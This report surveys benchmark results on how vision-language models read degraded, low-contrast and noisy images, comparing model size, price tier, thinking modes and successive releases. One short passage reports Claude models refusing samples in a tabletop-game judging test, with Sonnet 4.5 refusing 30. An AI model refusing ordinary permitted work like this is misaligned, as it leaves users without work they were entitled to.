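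One alternative to a yes-or-no test is to show two patterns side by side and ask which has the higher contrast. A model that always picks the right-hand pattern gets only half the answers correct, and its bias is visible when the two contrasts are equal. Researchers have long used this design with people, as in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026). *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Qwen 2.5 7B, whose choices varied systematically with the difference in contrast. In a similar task, the model judged which of two circles was larger, and the fitted curve implied that it would choose the lower circle only 12.5% of the time when the two were the same size. A yes-or-no test would have mixed that bias into the threshold estimate.

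### Thresholds by size and generation

Chen and colleagues' main experiment used 1,008 photographs and a stricter rule. For each photograph, they raised the severity one level at a time until the model reported a difference, and they accepted that level only if the model also reported a difference at the next two levels. The table gives the average contrast threshold. A lower threshold means the model detected a smaller change.

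| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B, 7B, 72B) | 36.4 | 25.7 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2-VL (2B, 7B, 72B) | 43.6 | 26.6 | 33.2 |
| InternVL2.5 (8B, 38B, 78B) | 26.2 | 22.8 | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 (3B, 16B, 27B) | over 50 | 30.4 | 48.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision (0.5B, 7B, 72B) | 49.2 | 47.1 | 34.7 |

The largest model beat the smallest in all five families, but the middle-sized one did best in three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which had seemed very sensitive, was the worst in its family. These results are hard to reconcile with the first experiment, because a model that answers yes to three-quarters of the mildest pairs should soon answer yes three times in a row. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

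Newer models did somewhat better. Qwen2.5-VL improved on Qwen2-VL by about one level at 7 billion parameters and four at 72 billion. Among the commercial models, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a threshold of 15.6, compared with 25.9 for the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o did slightly better than Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 15.0, and Qwen-VL-Max was at 32.1.

Some of the advantage of larger models comes from writing better answers. For several models, including the whole DeepSeek-VL2 family and the two smaller LLaVA-OneVision models, more than 80% of responses were invalid, mostly because they lacked the required explanation. Invalid answers counted as failures to notice a difference, which raised the threshold, so a small model may have seen a difference that it failed to describe.

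The human threshold was 3.4, far below every model's, but people had an easier task. They adjusted a slider until they saw the image flicker, while the models compared two still images.

The contrast formula replaces each pixel value x with 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − 0.5))), with k falling from 5 to 0.5 over the 50 levels. At k = 5, black becomes 8% grey and white becomes 92%, but the contrast between mid-greys rises by a quarter. It doesn't drop below its original value until about level 12, so at the levels where people first noticed a change, much of the picture may have looked harsher instead of fainter. By level 36, the average level at which Qwen2.5-VL-3B detected a change, black has become 29% grey and white 71%.

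Separate thresholds for brightness and contrast also don't predict what happens when both change. Chen and colleagues selected photographs in which the models had detected only large changes to either, then altered brightness and contrast by a fifth of the threshold amount each. Qwen2.5-VL-72B detected no difference in any of the images, but Gemini 1.5 Pro detected one in 57% of them. A model may therefore detect a difference in a badly lit, faded receipt even if it would detect neither fault alone.

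A low detection threshold is not the same as robustness, because a model can detect damage and still answer correctly, or miss it and answer wrongly. Chen and colleagues compressed images to roughly the point where each model would begin to detect the damage, then tested 14 kinds of question. LLaVA-OneVision-72B needed much heavier compression than InternVL2.5-78B to reach that point. Even so, none of its answers changed on ten of the 14 kinds, while some of InternVL's changed on all of them.

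### Commercial models in 2026

No published study appears to have measured contrast thresholds, or reading accuracy at several contrast levels, in commercial models released in 2026. The closest result is for a single low-contrast setting. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to describe charts from scientific papers. GPT-4o compared each description with one written by experts, and the researchers converted its judgements into a score from 0 to 100.

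| Model | Original with caption (250 charts) | Original without caption (100 charts) | Low contrast (100 charts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 89.6 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2 | 89.3 | 85.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.8 | 82.6 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 74.4 | 77.3 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9 | 78.5 | 76.0 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro described the low-contrast charts best, but they also described the originals best. Among the Qwen models, the largest led at low contrast by about two points. Its score fell by 4.8 or 3.0 points from the original charts, depending on which original score is the baseline, and either way it fell more than the 8-billion-parameter model's. The 30-billion-parameter model either lost 1.6 points or gained 1.3. These differences are too small and too dependent on the baseline to show that size helps with faint charts.

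*Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (Ide, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) varied contrast by printing text in six shades, from near-black to near-white, on a white background. It tested only four older open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so its results don't cover current commercial models or differences in size. Three of the four could barely answer questions about the printed text at all.

*Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026) tested a related ability by comparing commercial models' ratings of contrast with people's. Qwen's and Gemini's ratings followed the order of people's ratings fairly closely (correlations of 0.86 and 0.79), and Claude's and Grok's less so (0.54 each). The reported significance levels imply that the comparison used only about seven items, and rating visible contrast is a different task from detecting the faintest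 pattern.

*Hawkeye* (2026) used clean, computer-generated eye charts to measure the smallest print that models could read. To get 90% of characters right, GPT-4o needed letters 7.2 pixels tall, and the newer GPT-5 needed 6.3. Most of the commercial models, and every Qwen3-VL model, needed about 5. In photographs of real scenes, accuracy began to fall when the text was about 20 pixels tall, so the chart thresholds are of little use for predicting how well a model reads a poor photo.

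Current commercial models can also miss large, coarse patterns that people see. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) combined two texts in one image, one drawn in fine outlines and the other in broad shading. When told what to look for, all six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, read at least 94% of the outlined text correctly but missed almost all of the shaded text, which people could read. At low resolution, the outlines became illegible and the models read the shaded text with high accuracy. The models could therefore detect the coarse pattern, but the fine outlines had apparently taken priority, so a threshold measured with one pattern at a time would not have predicted the failure.

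## Price, product tier and thinking time

Buyers of commercial models can pay for a higher tier, longer thinking or finer image detail, each of which might help with a noisy or low-contrast image. OpenAI's *API Pricing* lists GPT-5.4 at $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, over three times the price of GPT-5.4 mini ($0.75 and $4.50). Thinking adds output tokens, so 2,000 thinking tokens would cost 3 cents with GPT-5.4. Finer detail adds input tokens. If each patch counts as one token, going from GPT-5.4's automatic limit of 2,500 patches to 10,000 adds about 2 cents per image.

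The best evidence for improving how models handle degraded images is for thinking, although asking a model to write out its steps can bring much of the same benefit. The few direct comparisons of product tiers showed almost no difference, and no published study appears to have tested image-detail settings on degraded images.

### OCR-Robust

The most detailed results come from OCR-Robust, a benchmark that *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* introduced in June 2026. OCR, or optical character recognition, converts pictures of text into typed text. The benchmark has 812 questions in two sets. The document set has 482 about receipts, street signs, handwriting, screenshots and printed mathematics, and the chart set has 330 about charts, tables and geometry diagrams. Many questions require combining figures from different parts of the image.

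The benchmark applies five corruptions at three severities each, for a total of 15 conditions. One corruption, colour shift, moves the red, green and blue channels of the image a few pixels apart. The 18 systems are four proprietary configurations, twelve open models and two pipelines that pair text extraction with a language model.

The composite score is the geometric mean of clean accuracy, retention and worst-case retention. For GPT-5.2 on charts, it is the cube root of 0.718 × 0.876 × 0.717, or 0.767.

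| System | Documents: clean (%) | Worst-case retention (%) | Composite | Charts: clean (%) | Worst-case retention (%) | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 79.1 | 93.2 | 0.902 | 69.7 | 87.0 | 0.840 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7 | 92.0 | 0.901 | 71.5 | 86.0 | 0.845 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7 | 79.9 | 0.816 | 71.8 | 71.7 | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.6 | 88.2 | 0.808 | 49.7 | 76.2 | 0.706 |
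| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 79.7 | 87.5 | 0.875 | 78.2 | 62.4 | 0.758 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 78.6 | 85.9 | 0.862 | 77.0 | 57.9 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 72.8 | 82.6 | 0.831 | 57.3 | 64.0 | 0.698 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.2 | 77.0 | 0.722 | 49.4 | 63.2 | 0.660 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 49.8 | 78.8 | 0.714 | 49.7 | 55.5 | 0.615 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 62.9 | 79.4 | 0.775 | 61.5 | 65.0 | 0.722 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 55.8 | 83.8 | 0.760 | 55.5 | 73.8 | 0.720 |
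| InternVL3.5-8B | 57.3 | 83.5 | 0.766 | 56.7 | 63.1 | 0.683 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 52.5 | 79.6 | 0.731 | 51.5 | 64.7 | 0.671 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 67.8 | 86.7 | 0.821 | 59.7 | 71.1 | 0.716 |
| MM-Eureka-Qwen-7B | 51.3 | 78.9 | 0.719 | 47.6 | 63.7 | 0.646 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 52.5 | 77.6 | 0.719 | 48.2 | 61.0 | 0.649 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 + GPT-5.1 | 52.9 | 75.3 | 0.711 | 26.4 | 80.5 | 0.593 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 + Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 65.2 | 79.6 | 0.787 | 48.8 | 66.5 | 0.666 |

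The paper concludes that higher clean accuracy need not mean stronger robustness, and the chart results support this. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking beat Gemini 3 Flash by almost 7 points on clean charts, but both averaged about 70% accuracy over the 15 conditions. In its worst condition, the Qwen model fell to 49%, while Gemini fell only to 62%.

In this test, clean accuracy was a fair guide to robustness for ordinary pages of text. Across the 18 systems, the correlation between clean accuracy and worst-case retention, calculated from the scores in the table, is 0.73 on documents and 0.02 on charts. Excluding one weak pipeline raises the chart correlation, but only to about 0.3. Colour shift reduced accuracy on charts the most, and at its strongest, several models lost over 40% of their clean accuracy.

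The pipelines did worse than the same language models given the images directly. GPT-5.1 answered 50% of clean chart questions from the image and 26% from extracted text. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, a later version of the extraction program, scored at least 92 out of 100 in all five conditions of a document test. But better text extraction may not close this gap, because a list of words and numbers can leave out the shape of a diagram.

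Two image corruptions together can lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. In a side test with GPT-5.1 on documents, pixelation combined with snow lowered accuracy by 12.7 points, nearly twice the sum of the two separate drops. For most other pairs, the combined drop was closer to the sum or smaller than it.

### What a higher tier buys

The paper also finds that proprietary models lead in robustness, but that lead comes mostly from Gemini 3 Flash, which is in Google's cheaper tier. The next table estimates accuracy on degraded images by multiplying clean accuracy by retention. The 100% cap on retention may make the averages slightly too low.

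| System | Tier | Documents, average | Charts, average | Charts, worst condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Flagship ($1.75 input, $14 output per million tokens) | 68% | 63% | 51% |
| GPT-5.1 | Earlier flagship | 60% | 46% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Cheaper tier | 80% | 70% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | Cheaper tier | 79% | 68% | 61% |

On documents, GPT-5.2 also has a lower composite score than four open models, including the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking. Its reasoning setting may explain part of the gap, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* page lists "none" as the default. If the researchers kept that default, they tested GPT-5.2 without reasoning against small models that used it. In another side test, GPT-5.4 scored 0.840 on documents, still below both Qwen Thinking models.

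None of this isolates the effect of tier, because the benchmark doesn't compare two tiers from one developer. Google's higher tier, Gemini 3 Pro, was used only to write questions. Along with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it wrote many of the document questions, which people then checked, so the two developers' models may have had a slight advantage over the open ones.

*MathReal* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested two tiers from the same developer. The benchmark contains 2,000 school mathematics questions in Chinese, which users photographed with their phones. The photos have blur, glare, shadows, tilted pages and handwriting, and the model gets only the photo. The paper reports results on 480 of the questions, with partial credit for multi-part questions.

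| What the buyer adds | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher tier | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 50.4% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 51.1% |
| Higher tier | o4-mini: 35.0% | o3: 35.4% |
| Thinking | Claude Sonnet 4: 14.7% | Claude Sonnet 4, thinking: 16.5% |
| Thinking | Doubao-seed-1.6: 51.4% | Doubao-seed-1.6-thinking: 43.9% |

The higher tier gained less than a percentage point in both cases, or two or three questions out of 480. The choice of developer mattered far more. The best model, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro, scored 53.9%, while GPT-4o scored 23.0%, below the open Qwen2.5-VL-72B at 27.2%. The language of the questions may explain part of that gap.

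Some models failed mainly at reading the photos. Grok 4 scored 5.4% from the photo alone but 57.7% when it also received the question as typed text. A buyer who chose Grok 4 for its mathematical ability would have got little use from it when working from photos alone.

These results have two limitations. Feng and colleagues kept a photo only if three models agreed that it showed a complete question, which probably removed many of the worst photos. They also had clean versions of only 175 of the 480 questions. On those, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking scored 11.8 points higher with the clean images and Llama 4 Maverick scored 12.0 points higher, but the paper's text doesn't give this difference for the two pairs of tiers. So although the tiers did about equally well on poor photos, their drops from clean images could still differ.

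OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, compared with $2 and $12 for GPT-5.6 Terra. No published test appears to show whether the more expensive model reads degraded images better.

### Small models on photographed clinical reports

Paying for a higher tier makes less sense if a small model already reads the images well enough. Neveditsin, Lingras and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives*, using printed ultrasound reports that staff at an Indian hospital had photographed with phones. They picked 60 of 340 reports at random and typed out the correct text. They compared three compact vision-language models with five OCR programs on character error rate, which is the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the output, divided by the length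 of the correct text.

| System | Character error rate | Numbers copied correctly | Seconds per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.1% | 95.0% | 55 |
| Phi-4 MM | 3.5% | 94.4% | 67 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 4.0% | 92.7% | 11 |
| GOT-OCR 2.0 | 10.1% | 83.2% | 5 |
| docTR | 10.8% | 88.4% | 0.8 |
| PaddleOCR | 11.1% | 67.4% | 14 |
| Surya | 13.5% | 82.1% | 1.7 |
| Tesseract | 18.9% | 75.6% | 0.6 |

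The three compact models made less than half as many character errors as the best OCR program. The differences between the three are within the margin of error, so the slower two were not clearly more accurate than the fastest. But even the best model got one number in twenty wrong, which matters in a medical report or a receipt.

Neveditsin and colleagues also had people rate each photo for blur, rotation, uneven light, text showing through from the back, and background clutter. The compact models' errors had little relation to these ratings, while Tesseract's errors rose with blur and shadow. This is limited evidence that the compact models are robust, because most of the photos were fairly good, with average ratings from 1.26 to 1.48 on a scale from 1 (little or none) to 3 (severe). The study also included no large or commercial model, so it can't show whether a higher tier would have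 copied more of the numbers correctly.

Buyers can also choose small models built specifically for documents. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 1,475 pages, each in clean, digitally degraded and re-photographed versions. Xiaomi-OCR-0, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored 79.5 on clean pages and 68.5 on re-photographed ones. The 3-billion-parameter dots.mocr dropped more, from 76.3 to 61.7.

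A specialised OCR model can be less robust than a general-purpose one. *GlotOCR Bench* (2026) compares clean pages with versions made to look like old documents. On widely used scripts, the specialised olmOCR-2 lost 19.7% of its clean accuracy, while the general-purpose GPT-4.1 lost 13.8%.

### Thinking before answering

Like *VLM-RobustBench*, OCR-Robust tests both step-by-step prompts and Qwen's separate Thinking models. The worst-condition figures below are clean accuracy multiplied by worst-case retention.

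| Model and mode | Documents, clean | Documents, worst condition | Charts, clean | Charts, worst condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, answer only | 54% | 42% | 49% | 31% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, step by step | 79% | 69% | 76% | 45% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 80% | 70% | 78% | 49% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, answer only | 50% | 39% | 50% | 28% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, step by step | 80% | 65% | 71% | 44% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 79% | 68% | 77% | 45% |
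| InternVL3.5-8B, answer only | 57% | 48% | 57% | 36% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, step by step | 75% | 64% | 62% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 74% | 72% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 79% | 74% | 70% | 61% |

With step-by-step prompting, all three open models in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* got more questions right in their worst condition, on both documents and charts. The gain on charts ranged from about 5 points for InternVL to 17 for the smaller Qwen. The paper's conclusion that step-by-step prompting improves clean accuracy but not worst-case robustness is true only of worst-case retention on charts, which rose for two models and fell for one.

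The prompt explains much of this gain. Under the standard prompt, models had to give only the answer, which makes questions that need several steps harder. On documents, an ordinary Qwen model with a step-by-step prompt did about as well as the Thinking version, so a buyer could try changing the prompt before paying for a different model. Gemini 3 Flash gained nothing from thinking, and the small losses in the table are within the margin of error.

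*MathReal* fits this explanation because it prompted every model to write out its reasoning. Thinking then added less than 2 points for Claude Sonnet 4, and Doubao-seed-1.6-thinking scored 7.5 points lower than Doubao-seed-1.6. Another way to use more computation is to have the model first transcribe the question and describe the figure, then solve the problem using both that text and the photo. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 51.1% to 61.9%, but Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking fell from 16.5% to 13.5%, possibly because of its own transcription errors.

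Thinking can't recover detail that the image has lost, as the worst image changes in *VLM-RobustBench* showed, but it can correct the answer when the model sees a shape and misinterprets it. The clearest example of this is in an eye-chart study from July 2026.

*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026) tested four commercial models on tumbling-E eye charts, where each letter E points left, right, up or down. Each chart had 61 letters that got smaller from row to row. The study tested the models through their chat apps, in a fast mode and a thinking mode.

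| Model | Fast | Thinking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 64.1% | 96.6% | +32.5 points |
| Gemini | 43.0% | 64.4% | +21.4 points |
| Claude | 76.3% | 78.9% | +2.6 points |
| GPT | 97.0% | 93.3% | −3.7 points |

Thinking changed which model came first, and it also took longer. Grok's median time rose from 8 seconds to 85, and GPT took 70 seconds even in fast mode.

Most of each model's errors followed one pattern. When Grok and Gemini misread a letter in fast mode, they usually answered that it faced right, as a normal E does. Claude misread every letter on the chart where all of them pointed up. Thinking largely eliminated Grok's bias toward right, but Claude still read only 35% of the upward letters correctly.

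The differences are less certain than the study's narrow margins of error imply. The study calculates those margins as if each letter were a separate test, but on a chart of identical letters the models nearly always gave the same direction for all 61. GPT made 549 errors in thinking mode, about as many as it would make by completely misreading nine charts. Its small decline could therefore be chance, but Grok's gain is probably too large to be. Wasif and colleagues also used clean, high-contrast charts, so the result may not apply to noisy or faded print.

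### Finer image detail

The evidence that finer detail is worth paying for is indirect and concerns print size. GPT-4o's standard handling would shrink the digits in the large receipt photo to about 6 pixels, just below the 7 or so that it needed on *Hawkeye*'s clean eye charts. Keeping more of the original resolution could therefore make such print legible. Testing this would require running one model on the same degraded images at two detail settings and comparing the gain with the gain on clean images.

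For large print in a grainy photo, the finer setting might do nothing or even hurt, because it also preserves more of the noise.

Chat apps add a complication because they may resize an image before the model receives it. Wasif and colleagues found that when the prompt included a rule for working out direction, Claude read 98.6% of the letters correctly through its programming interface and about 72% through the app in fast mode. Without the rule, the programming interface scored 50.1% and the app about 80%, as calculated from the reported effect of the rule. The app and the programming interface also differ in hidden instructions and possibly in model version, so the study can't show how much image size contributed.

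A higher detail setting also can't help if the photo is already small enough for the model to process without shrinking it. The photographed clinical reports averaged about 970 × 1,240 pixels. At 32 pixels per patch side, a page that size needs only about 1,200 patches, less than half of GPT-5.4's limit on its automatic setting. A sharper or closer photo of such a page could still add detail.

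## Release generations and cases where an older model wins

A buyer can wait for the next release instead of paying for a higher tier. To measure what a new release adds, researchers run the same test on two successive models in one developer's line, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5. Newer models usually do better on ordinary photographs. Fewer studies have compared generations on degraded images, and in some of those studies the older model does better.

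### What changes between two releases

Successive models usually differ in more than release date, for example in size, price or how they handle images. Qwen3-VL-235B has more total parameters than Qwen2.5-VL-72B but uses fewer for each token. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% below GPT-6 Astra. GPT-4o shrinks a large receipt photo that GPT-6 Astra keeps at full size.

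Releases also differ in how often they decline to answer. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) used Claude models, among others, as judges in a test based on a tabletop game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 30 samples, Sonnet 4.6 refused two and Sonnet 5 refused eight. The affected models' scores exclude those samples, and counting them as errors would have penalised Sonnet 4.5 the most.

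These differences matter to anyone who wants to know whether a developer's newer training has made its models more robust, but a buyer can ignore them because the model comes with all of them.

Older models sometimes win on tests without images too. In the tabletop test, GPT-5.4 scored worse than GPT-5 (18.2% against 14.3%, where lower is better), and GPT-5.5 beat both with 7.2%. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) tested successive releases of three commercial model lines on science questions and found Claude Opus 4.8 less accurate than Opus 4.7. A new model that does worse than its predecessor on degraded images therefore doesn't necessarily have worse vision.

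### GPT-4o against GPT-5

The best-documented reversal between two commercial models comes from *VB* (Tripathi, 2026), a benchmark of what can and can't be seen in a photograph. It has 100 families of scenes, each with two photographs and two questions. The second photograph shows the same scene after one physical change, such as moving the camera closer to a sign. The second question asks the opposite of the first, for example whether a serial number is unreadable instead of readable.

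With the first photograph and the first question, the claim is false. Changing either the photograph or the question makes it true. These three combinations give 300 scored items. For each item, a model must output "visibly true", "visibly false" or "abstain", and a confidence from 0 to 1.

The table shows the three pairs of commercial models. The numbers of right and wrong answers are calculated from the accuracies that Tripathi reports.

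| Model | Final score | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.728 | 236 | 48 | 16 | 83.1% |
| GPT-5 | 0.625 | 189 | 33 | 78 | 85.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.678 | 224 | 58 | 18 | 79.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.727 | 230 | 56 | 14 | 80.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.476 | 159 | 111 | 30 | 58.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.570 | 193 | 89 | 18 | 68.4% |

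GPT-5 scored a tenth of a point lower than a model it was meant to replace, although it was slightly more accurate on the items it answered. The whole gap comes from confidence-aware accuracy, which makes up 70% of the final score. The other three components together contribute 0.19 to each GPT model's total.

Confidence-aware accuracy gives a right answer as many points as the model's stated confidence. A wrong answer gets 0 and an abstention gets 0.25. The average over the 300 items was 0.769 for GPT-4o and 0.622 for GPT-5. Multiplying by 300 and subtracting the credit for abstentions leaves 226.7 points from right answers for GPT-4o and 167.1 for GPT-5. If an abstention earned *a* points instead of 0.25, the totals would be:

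GPT-4o: 226.7 + 16*a*

GPT-5: 167.1 + 78*a*

These are equal when *a* = 59.6/62, or about 0.96. GPT-4o's right answers also earned an average of 0.96, so GPT-5 could tie only if an abstention earned as much as a right answer. The result therefore doesn't depend on Tripathi giving unusually low credit for abstentions.

GPT-4o's lead over GPT-5 depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. GPT-5 gave 47 fewer right answers than GPT-4o, but also 15 fewer wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, GPT-5 comes out ahead once a wrong answer loses slightly more than three points. Someone reading the dose on a medicine label might accept fewer right answers in exchange for fewer wrong ones, but someone sorting holiday photos probably wouldn't.

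### Did GPT-5 see less?

Accuracy on answered items doesn't settle this, because the difference between GPT-5's 85.1% and GPT-4o's 83.1% is within the margin of error and GPT-5 may have skipped the hardest items. To match GPT-4o's 236 right answers, GPT-5 would have needed 47 of its 78 skipped items, or 60%, when guessing would give 50%. Tripathi didn't make the models answer every item, so we don't know whether GPT-5 could have done this. On *Hawkeye*'s clean eye charts, GPT-5 could read slightly smaller print than GPT-4o, which is some evidence that poorer vision isn't the explanation.

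The instructions may explain part of the difference. They told the models to abstain rather than guess if they lacked "reasonable confidence", but didn't define that threshold. Every scored item had a definite answer, so abstaining was never the right response.

Two other features of the score put a cautious model at a disadvantage. First, a wrong answer earns zero at any confidence, so a model does best by always reporting full confidence. GPT-5's confidence averaged about 0.88 on its correct answers, compared with 0.96 for GPT-4o, and this difference accounts for about a third of the gap in the main component. Second, two-thirds of the scored claims are true, so a program that ignored the photographs and always answered "visibly true" with full confidence would get 0.667 on the main component, more than GPT-5.

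Only 13 of the 100 families concern darkness, glare or distance, and Tripathi gives no separate scores for them. Even these mostly test something other than reading a degraded image. For example, a model can score by correctly reporting that a distant sign is unreadable. The reversal is therefore only indirect evidence about how the two models handle noise or faint print.

Abstention could matter more in a test that does use degraded images. Suppose noise makes 40 out of 100 four-option questions unreadable. A model that guesses will get about 10 of the 40 right, while one that declines to answer will get none. The score of the model that declines then drops about 10 points more, though both models read equally well.

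A bias toward answering "Yes" can also make an older model look more robust. In one example, *What do your logits know?* (2026) added increasing Gaussian noise to an image and asked, "Is there a gray sphere in the image?" The correct answer was yes. Qwen3-VL-8B switched to "No" at a fairly low noise level, while the older Llama-3.2-11B kept answering "Yes" up to the highest level. Llama may only be biased toward "Yes", and with heavy enough noise, "No" may be the more reasonable answer.

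### The Gemini and Claude pairs

The newer Gemini and Claude models both beat the older ones on VB, but neither result clearly shows better vision. Gemini 3.1 Pro got only six more items right than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nearly all of its 0.049 lead comes from the component that measures whether a model is more confident when it is right. The newer model scored 0.394 on this and the older one −0.106, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence was slightly misleading. The improvement is useful, especially for someone who wants to check only the doubtful answers by hand.

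Claude's gain was larger, at 34 more correct answers. But the comparison is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which is both a newer generation and a higher tier. Either difference, or both, could explain the gain.

### Successive open models under noise

Open-weight models allow a more direct test, because outsiders can run old and new versions on the same damaged images. *Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) studies unusually large values inside vision-language models and also reports the accuracy of 25 models on 200 yes-or-no questions about photographs. The table shows the results in percent for clean images and for images with Gaussian noise at a standard deviation of 0.45, more than four times the strongest level in *VLM-RobustBench*.

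| Model, older first | Clean | Strong noise | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 89.0 | 79.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.5 | 73.0 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.0 | 78.0 | 11.0 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 90.0 | 79.5 | 10.5 |
| Molmo2-8B | 90.0 | 79.0 | 11.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 87.0 | 80.5 | 6.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 92.5 | 79.5 | 13.0 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 6 points (12 questions) lower than its predecessor on noisy images, and Qwen3-VL-8B recovered most of that loss. The newer LLaVA model scored 5.5 points higher than the older one on clean images but one point lower on noisy ones. One point is only two questions, so the safest reading of the LLaVA and Molmo results is that the newer models did not improve under strong noise.

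At 32 billion parameters, the newer Qwen did much better. Ngnawé and colleagues gave the larger Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL models the same 200 questions with six kinds of corruption, in a separate run:

| Image | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Newer model's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.0% | 89.5% | 2.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.5% | 78.5% | 8.0 |
| Shot noise | 79.5% | 81.5% | 2.0 |
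| Gaussian blur | 79.0% | 88.0% | 9.0 |
| Contrast | 81.0% | 88.5% | 7.5 |
| JPEG compression | 85.0% | 88.0% | 3.0 |
| Increased brightness | 84.5% | 87.0% | 2.5 |

Qwen3-VL-32B led on every kind of image, and its lead was at least three times as large with Gaussian noise, blur and altered contrast as on clean images. Better general ability would not normally widen the gap like that, so this is the clearest evidence so far that a new release improved robustness itself. The models have equal parameter counts, which makes size an unlikely explanation. However, the test was small, and the 7.5-point lead on contrast amounts to 15 questions. It also did not cover dim light, because the brightness corruption made the photographs lighter.

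The InternVL results show that such comparisons can be unstable. In the first run, InternVL3.5-8B scored 79.0% under the strong noise, well ahead of InternVL2-8B at 72.5%. In the second run, at the same noise level, InternVL3.5-8B scored 72.0%, which would put it slightly behind. The Qwen models' scores changed by at most one point between runs, so their comparison is more reliable.

### Photographed documents

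Two generations of Gemini and Qwen have scores on photographs of documents, which are closer to a photo of a receipt. *Real5-OmniDocBench* (2026) physically recreates an existing document test under five conditions, including uneven lighting, photographs of a screen, and skew, where the camera views the page at an angle. *PaddleOCR-VL-1.5* (2026) gives these overall scores, out of 100:

| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Qwen3-VL-235B |
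|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographed from a screen | 87.11 | 88.86 | 86.48 | 89.27 |
| Lighting | 87.97 | 89.53 | 87.25 | 89.27 |
| Skew | 89.07 | 89.45 | 86.90 | 86.56 |

The newer model did better in five of the six comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.8 points. On skewed pages, the older Qwen did better by a third of a point. That gap is too small to matter to a buyer, but it is still a poor result for the newer model, which has far more total parameters.

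The lighting in this test was apparently too mild to reveal much about robustness. Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.47 on flat, evenly lit scans and 89.53 under the varied lighting, so the lighting did not lower its score on average. Part of the newer models' lead probably reflects better document reading in general.

### GPT-5.1 against GPT-5.2

OCR-Robust, the benchmark of corrupted documents and charts, includes another pair of commercial models one release apart, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was the better model to use, but the older GPT-5.1 was more robust. Each model may have done worst under a different corruption.

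| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Newer model's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, clean | 61% | 75% | 14 |
| Documents, worst condition | 53% | 60% | 6 |
| Charts, clean | 50% | 72% | 22 |
| Charts, worst condition | 38% | 51% | 14 |

On documents, GPT-5.2 lost about 15 points in its worst condition, twice as many as GPT-5.1. Its 14-point lead over GPT-5.1 on clean documents shrank by more than half on the worst images.

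The OCR-Robust composite score on documents rose slightly from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 and again to GPT-5.4. The benchmark doesn't test noise or low contrast, so this improvement may not extend to grainy or faded receipts.

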